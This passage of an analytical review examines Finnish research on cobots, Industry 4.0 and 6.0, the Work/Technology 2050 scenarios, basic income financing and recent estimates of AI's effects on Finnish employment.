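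*Industry 4.0 in Finland* (Khan, Kauppila and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2018 article as evidence that manufacturing jobs have recently returned to Finland. The article cannot support that claim, because it offers only two cases and a warning about coincidence. The paper also cites it for the point that Finnish manufacturers must be flexible, reliable and able to supply state-of-the-art technology. This closely resembles praise quoted in the article, which Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, gave Valmet Automotive when presenting it with a supplier award.

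### Robots beside people, and the circular economy

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are robot arms light enough to share a workspace with people. According to Ullakko and colleagues, the Danish firm Universal Robots changed the market in the 2010s with an arm suited to working next to a person because it has little inertia and can sense force. They expected production cells with such robots to spread dramatically within five years, though they thought safety law would slow the spread. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put cobots at about a tenth of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023.

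In *Collaborative Robots*, a short overview of research on collaborative robots (cobots), Knudsen and Kaivo-oja (2020) describe a fast-growing market, connect cobots with Industry 4.0 and note a "strange, but distinct" shortage of literature reviews. Cobots seem to be the strongest example of machines complementing workers, but an employer can also use one to have a single worker do what two did before. A literature overview cannot show which use is more common.

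The overview did reach engineers. The journal lists 21 later works that cite Knudsen and Kaivo-oja's overview, on subjects from sensors to the adoption of cobots by small Chinese firms. One uses market indices named after Lauraéus and Kaivo-oja, so it probably comes from the same group. Another, on whether workers who deal with robots are "new Luddites", covers stress, job satisfaction and harmful behaviour at work. Its subject is close to the gap in knowledge about workers' well-being that the EU-OSHA paper pointed out in 2015.

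The centre's work on the circular economy, in which firms repair, reuse and recycle products instead of discarding them, is less substantial. *Bridging Industry 4.0 and Circular Economy* (Knudsen and Kaivo-oja, 2018), a blog post, collects research suggesting that digital technology and big data make such an economy easier to run. This is plausible, because a firm that knows where its products are and how worn they are can recover them more cheaply. But Knudsen and Kaivo-oja also call it an "obvious fact" that combining Industry 4.0 with the circular economy leads towards a green economy. That is not obvious, since cheaper and more customised production could also lead people to buy more.

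### Industry 6.0 and the shortage of skills

In 2021 the three colleagues contributed to *From Industry X to Industry 6.0* (Kuosmanen, Villman and colleagues, 2021), a much more ambitious white paper that urges Finland to define and lead the next industrial revolution. Allied ICT Finland, an alliance linking universities and research institutes with technology companies, published it in a series that also carries the name of Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency.

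In the paper, Industry 6.0 follows two earlier stages. Industry 4.0 connects machines, and Industry 5.0, a term from the European Commission, adds sustainability, resilience and the well-being of workers. Industry 6.0 would be "ubiquitous, customer-driven, virtualized, antifragile manufacturing", where antifragile systems are those that improve under shocks. A customer might photograph a rough sketch and click "make it". Factories would sell production capacity much as Amazon sells computing power, and making a single copy of a product would become affordable.

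Business Finland's edition of the paper, *From Industry X to Industry 6.0* (2021), predicts this change in 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036. It also predicts that the human role in manufacturing will change dramatically, but does not estimate how many people would still work there. Industry 6.0 is hard to test because it is partly a forecast and partly a goal. If the sketch-to-product factory has not arrived by 2036, supporters of the idea can say that Finland did not invest enough.

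According to the assessment of Finland in 2021, larger companies had more or less reached the level of Industry 4.0, while small and medium-sized ones varied widely. Getting data out of old systems was a major bottleneck. Finnish industry depended on American software and Chinese components, and it lacked IT specialists, above all in software. Innala had already reported a shortage of about 15,000 software specialists in Finland four years earlier.

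Khan and colleagues reach a similar view. They cite rankings that put Finland first or second in Europe for Industry 4.0, but see problems in an ageing population, a gap between the skills of traditional factory workers and those that new jobs require, and small firms' reluctance to invest. Coding has been part of the national school curriculum since 2016, which will help future workers more than older workers already in factories. The agreement between the two texts is weak confirmation because three of the eight people who wrote the review also co-wrote the white paper, and three more appear in it as contributing experts.

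Training also has to fit the firm. Kaivo-oja's slides for a project network, *Industry 4.0/Teollisuus 4.0* (2021), adapt a German four-level scale. Manufacturers at the lowest level work as they always have. Those at the second can imagine reaching Industry 4.0 in five to ten years, those at the third already get more output from their labour and capital, and those at the top want to be among the leaders. Each step up requires new skills as well as new machines, so a course in data analysis would probably be of little use to a firm at the lowest level that collects no data.

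The warnings of 2015 to 2017 concerned a lack of jobs for average workers, whereas the later texts focus on a shortage of skilled workers. Both problems can occur at once if people who lose routine jobs cannot do the work employers need. Retraining then matters a great deal, but the white paper devotes far more space to research than to displaced workers.

Its five proposals are a minister for science and technology, sharper regional strategies, a virtual university with about ten new professors of industrial information technology, a shared test factory, and a scheme to speed up digitalisation in companies. The editors and authors all worked at universities or at VTT, so they were recommending money for institutions like their own. They may still be right that Finland needs the professors, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

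There is little sign that the government took up this agenda. Its Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme, which the paper praises, began in 2020, so the paper cannot have prompted it. Knudsen and Kaivo-oja returned to the subject in *Robotiikka ja automaatio vievät meitä teolliseen murrokseen* (2024) ("Robotics and automation are taking us into an industrial upheaval"), a one-page popular article in the centre's newsletter.

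## Artificial intelligence and employment to 2050: scenarios and later Finnish evidence

Work/Technology 2050, a study of artificial intelligence (AI) and the global labour force, looks further ahead than any other work by researchers with ties to the centre. The study is by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers with a secretariat in Washington. Kuusi and Heinonen (2020) presented it to Finnish readers and criticised parts of it in *Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* ("Future paths from narrow to strong AI").

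### Work/Technology 2050

Sirkka Heinonen, co-author of the centre's 25-year review, is an emerita professor of futures studies at the University of Turku. Osmo Kuusi is an adjunct professor at Aalto University who has also written with Kaivo-oja. The scenarios belong to the Millennium Project, whose head, Jerome Glenn, wrote the final report. The centre played a smaller part. Heinonen and colleagues discussed the draft scenarios with participants in a workshop, and the centre published the results in 2016.

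The study ran from 2015 to 2019. More than 300 people from 45 countries took part in an online Delphi study about the future of work. The organisers then wrote three draft scenarios, and more than 450 people commented on them. Workshops in about 20 countries produced around 250 proposals for action, and five expert panels rated 94 of them.

These are large numbers for a Delphi study, but the network's national groups picked the participants, and Kuusi and Heinonen describe the people who rated the proposals as mainly futures researchers. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of that profession.

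The scenarios distinguish narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, from general AI, which copes independently with many kinds of tasks much as a person does. A third level, superintelligence, would outperform people at most tasks. Kuusi and Heinonen arrange the scenarios by how fast general AI develops and how widely countries adopt a basic income:

| Scenario | General AI | Basic income | Work around 2050 |
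|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | Slower development, uneven use | Spreads gradually | Large companies keep their power, and many people compete worldwide for small jobs |
| Political/Economic Turmoil | Fast development | Comes too slowly | Few people have regular jobs, and crime and terrorism spread |
| If Humans Were Free | Fast development | Spreads worldwide | Income no longer depends on work, and people choose what to do |

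The first two scenarios include figures for a world labour force of six billion. In the first, two billion people have permanent jobs, two billion are self-employed, one billion live on subsistence work and one billion are looking for work. In the second, only one billion have jobs and one billion are self-employed. The other four billion get by on subsistence work, are unemployed or take whatever income they can find, including from crime.

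All three scenarios assume that general AI will be in common use by about 2050 at the latest, so "slower" means slower within a 30-year period. None covers a future in which AI stalls, or one in which AI advances quickly, basic income fails to spread and new jobs appear anyway. The second and third scenarios both have fast AI and differ mainly in basic income and the politics behind it, so basic income appears to determine whether the result is despair or freedom. The scenarios illustrate the study's argument about basic income but do not test it.

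### Paying for a basic income

Kuusi and Heinonen interpret basic income broadly, as a living that does not depend on supply and demand in the world labour market. A state could require people to study or do public work in return. In the third scenario's financing plan, closing tax havens would provide 20% of the money, value added tax 12%, and taxes on robots, on carbon and on fortunes made from new technology 11% each. Smaller shares would come from a tax on international transfers, a minimum corporate tax and state-owned companies.

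This plan comes closer than the centre's factory research to answering Kaivo-oja's 2013 question about how to tax and share the income from robots, but percentages alone do not show whether it is affordable. If Finland paid €560 a month to each of its roughly 4.5 million adults, the cost would be about €30 billion a year before any savings on other benefits, and the robot tax would have to raise about €3.3 billion of that. Whether it could depends on what counts as a robot and whether firms would move their machines abroad.

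The €560 figure comes from Finland's own trial, which paid that amount to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. In the third scenario, trials like this one have shown that unconditional payments encourage people to seek work. In the first-year Finnish results, however, employment did not differ significantly between the recipients and a comparison group on ordinary unemployment benefits. Among recipients, 55% rated their health as good or very good, against 46% in the comparison group, and fewer reported stress.

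Kuusi and Heinonen answer that the trial does not undermine the scenario because the comparison group also had a basic safety net. This is a fair point about crime and destitution, which a safety net may already prevent, but it is not an adequate defence of the claim about work. The trial also took place in an economy with jobs to apply for, so it could not show how people would live on a basic income if AI had taken most of the jobs.

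The panels were not especially keen on basic income either. On a scale up to 10, the three proposals about it scored between 6.3 and 6.8 for effectiveness, while three proposals to prepare for general AI scored between 7.0 and 7.2. The two highest-rated proposals were about education. Teaching creativity, critical thinking and similar abilities scored 8.4, and teaching about alternative futures, in the way schools now teach history, scored 8.0. The high score for teaching about futures is not very surprising, since most of the raters were futures researchers.

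Small differences between these scores mean little, because some raters used a scale from 1 to 10 and others a scale from 1 to 5. Kuusi and Heinonen doubled the scores from the shorter scale, so its midpoint became 6, while the midpoint of the longer scale is 5.5. They warn that averaging lowers the ranking of divisive proposals, even though one of those might prove decisive. They also think the study paid far too little attention to climate change and to population growth in Africa and the Middle East.

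### Work and accidents in 2030

The centre's own staff were more cautious when they looked only ten years ahead. The Finnish Workers' Compensation Center, which coordinates Finland's compulsory insurance against work accidents and occupational diseases, asked them for a general review as part of its centenary. Juha Kaskinen, then the research centre's director, and Riikka Saarimaa, then its research coordinator, presented the review in *Työn tulevaisuus* ("The future of work") (Kaskinen and Saarimaa, 2022).

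They reviewed existing research on trends and held two small workshops in February and March 2020. The seven experts came mainly from occupational health and insurance, and two of them worked for the body that commissioned the report. The experts split into two groups and filled in a futures table, in which each row lists several possible states of one important variable. Choosing one state from every row gives a path to the future.

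In the row on technology, for example, the first group put healthier new technologies that replace dangerous ones in its desirable future, new technologies with unexpected harmful effects in the future to avoid, and an overall situation much like that of 2020 in the probable future. The group saw no reason to expect a significant change in total health risk within ten years.

In the probable future for 2030, robots and other technology have replaced many manual occupations, and machines have taken over some office and expert work. Job content and industries have nevertheless changed fairly slowly. People still build houses, manage forests and care for patients, so physical accidents continue. Mental strain grows as more work involves handling information. Insurers then find it hard to establish whether work or something else in a person's life was the main cause of an illness.

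In the desirable future, firms automate processes that use dangerous substances, and robots help people with heavy work. One of the two groups feared that employers would use technology mainly to cut costs and send people home to work, where they would move less and meet fewer colleagues. The other feared that high-technology services would leave Finland and the country would return to traditional industry and more physical work. This fear of too little advanced technology is almost the opposite of the one that started the debate in 2013.

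Kaskinen and Saarimaa do not quantify accidents, which limits the report's use to insurers. They cite an official forecast of Finnish labour needs, in which about 1.04 million of the people employed in 2016, or 46%, would leave working life by 2035, and about 1.15 million jobs would open up. A country that loses so many workers to retirement can automate a good deal without creating mass unemployment, provided that the remaining workers can do the jobs that are left.

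Kaskinen and Saarimaa expected no sudden change by 2030 in the skills and training people need. Of their claims, this one has probably aged worst, because later in the year they published it, ChatGPT made language models available to anyone with a browser.

### An economic model of robotisation

In October 2018 the Prime Minister's Office published *Robotisaation ja automatisaation vaikutukset Suomen kansantalouteen 2030* ("The effects of robotisation and automation on the Finnish economy in 2030") by Ventä, Honkatukia and colleagues (2018), which did give figures for 2030. They first estimated, partly from interviews with managers, how much automation would raise productivity in several industries. They then put such estimates into a model of the whole economy, in which households, firms and the public sector respond to prices until supply equals demand. They measured the effect of robots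 as the difference between the model's result and a baseline without the extra automation.

| Sector | Productivity gain by 2030 | Expected effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 40% | Current jobs are safe and total demand for workers grows |
| Logistics | 100%, in warehouses only | Total staff grow at least as fast as the economy |
| Retail and wholesale | 25% | About 20% fewer people |
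| Health and care | 3% | Demand for workers does not fall |
| Property and construction | 0% | Employment holds steady or grows |

Together, the changes would raise national output about 6% above the baseline in 2030, adding almost half a percentage point to annual growth. Most of the gain would come from workers and capital moving to industries where they produce more. If hospitals need fewer logistics workers, for instance, export firms can hire those no longer needed.

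The table shows how much employment depends on demand. A shop that becomes 25% more productive can sell the same amount with 20% fewer staff (1 / 1.25 = 0.8), and a factory that becomes 40% more productive can make the same amount with 29% fewer. Ventä and colleagues expect no such loss because they think Finnish factories will become more competitive and sell much more abroad. This could well happen, but competitors in Germany or China can also buy robots.

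Ventä and colleagues conclude that total employment will grow. Their model gives weaker support for this, since the change in labour contributes −0.2 percentage points to output when they combine all the scenarios. The model is also poorly suited to testing Ford's second hypothesis, that new jobs for average workers will stop appearing, because workers released by one industry become available to others as prices adjust. The calculations also leave out the extra cost of introducing the robots, so the 6% is closer to a potential gain than to a forecast.

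Like the futures workshops, the model relies on expert opinion, as Ventä and colleagues acknowledge any assessment of 2030 must. The model adds consistency, because if one industry takes on more workers, they have to come from somewhere, which a scenario writer can easily forget. But the model follows known industries, and a government cannot use it alone to decide what to do if the productivity estimates are badly wrong.

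### Who advised the government in 2018

Two other government publications of 2018 covered the same subject. For one of them, *Pitkän aikavälin politiikalla läpi murroksen* ("Through the transition with long-term policy") (Anttila, Eranti and colleagues, 2018), the think tank Demos Helsinki and the research centre VTT interviewed experts and surveyed the population about desirable futures of work. This was the kind of foresight work that the Finland Futures Research Centre does, and it served as background for the government's report on the future.

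Anttila and colleagues' source list has no entry under Kaivo-oja, Heinonen or Kuusi, but it includes a 2015 article on foresight workshops co-written by Toni Ahlqvist, who now heads the centre. Ventä and colleagues list ETLA's exposure estimates among their sources, but nothing by the centre. Citations are a narrow measure of influence, and the centre had its own channel to Parliament through the Committee for the Future. Still, if its warnings about robots had shaped the government's thinking, these source lists would probably include more of its work.

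The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment used a working group under Osmo Soininvaara, a former minister. Its report, *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of AI"), edited by Koski and Husso (2018), takes its main figures from the consultancy McKinsey: AI would destroy about 15% of Finnish jobs by 2030, and Finland should prepare to retrain a million people.

Soininvaara points out in the opening chapter that Finland had lost jobs faster than this in earlier decades. He argues that people then usually moved to better-paid work, whereas many may now have to accept lower pay. This concern is more specific than mass unemployment, and employment figures alone would not show the fall in pay. The group proposed a personal training account for every Finn, with contributions from the state, employers and workers.

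### One fifth at risk and slow adoption

By 2026 there was evidence about the use of AI itself. In a background paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Renault (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market*, estimates that about one fifth of Finnish workers are at risk of losing their jobs to AI. The calculation has three steps:

1. An existing index scores each occupation's exposure by linking ten uses of AI, such as recognising images, to 52 human abilities that jobs require.
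2. A second index scores complementarity. It takes account of matters such as responsibility, communication and the consequences of mistakes, which make it more likely that AI will support a worker than replace one.
3. Renault splits the occupations at the median of each index and counts the Finnish workers in each group, using the EU's labour force survey for 2023.

About 39% of workers, including many teachers and engineers, have high exposure and high complementarity. Another 19%, such as software developers, finance professionals and secretaries, have high exposure and low complementarity, and these are the workers at risk. The remaining 42% have low exposure. The group at risk includes 26% of people with higher education and 12% of the least educated. In ETLA's 2014 estimate, by contrast, better-paid occupations were generally safer.

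Because the measure uses medians, an occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the middle occupation, however capable AI is. If every exposure score doubled, the same occupations would still be above the median and the share at risk would still be 19%. Renault therefore warns that exposure here is relative. The 19% figure is best read as a guide to who is likely to feel the effects first.

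Renault cites research by Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, who used data on the whole population and found little effect of AI on Finnish employment so far. He also cites American evidence that employment has fallen among early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. An average for the whole labour market could hide a similar fall in Finland for some time.

Slow adoption is one likely reason. Researchers on the WorkAI project, funded by the Finnish Work Environment Fund, followed 2,109 Finnish employees through three survey rounds and interviewed 54 people in six organisations. Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland* reports that mainly highly educated employees use AI at work and that Finland is close to the European average. Many employees saw AI as a possible threat to their professional identity.

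Renault, by contrast, puts Finnish companies among Europe's most frequent users of AI. In 2024, 25% of those with at least ten employees used it, nearly twice the share of a year earlier. Both findings can be right, because a company counts as a user if it has one AI tool in one department, even if most of its staff never use it. The number of people whose daily tasks change is a more useful measure for studying employment, and the WorkAI survey comes closer to measuring that. However, a survey of employees is less suited to detecting jobs that firms have decided not to fill.

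### The pace of AI and the pace of its use

Finnish scenario writers disagree about how capable AI will become. In the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Artificial intelligence and demographic change are shaping the work life* (2025), research professor Tuomo Alasoini calls AI a tool and expects people to keep tasks that need tacit knowledge, creativity and social understanding. The institute's scenarios therefore depend on how employers introduce the technology. Work/Technology 2050 assumed that machines would eventually do many of these tasks too.

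Recent progress favours the bolder assumption. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put this length at about an hour, doubling about every seven months. Its report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

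These are largely software tasks, so the trend is weak evidence about nursing or plumbing. But for computer work, 2050 now looks like a late date for general AI. Kuusi and Heinonen had good reasons for caution in 2020, when IBM's Watson had disappointed hospitals. They also recalled that people tend to overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

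The scenarios put the development and use of AI on the same axis. Finland in 2026 has access to rapidly improving AI but is adopting it rather slowly, so it fits neither "slower" nor "fast". The gap between development and use gives the country time to prepare, but nobody knows how long it will last.

The effect on Finland depends on how quickly jobs disappear. Finland has about 2.6 million people in work, so the fifth that Renault estimates are exposed is about 500,000. If, as an extreme case, all these jobs disappeared over 20 years, Finland would lose 25,000 a year. That is less than half of the roughly 55,000 people a year who leave working life in the official forecast, so the country might still be short of workers. If the jobs disappeared over three years, the loss would be about 167,000 a year, three times as many as leave, and Finland would need the income support and retraining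 that its scenario writers have been discussing since 2013.
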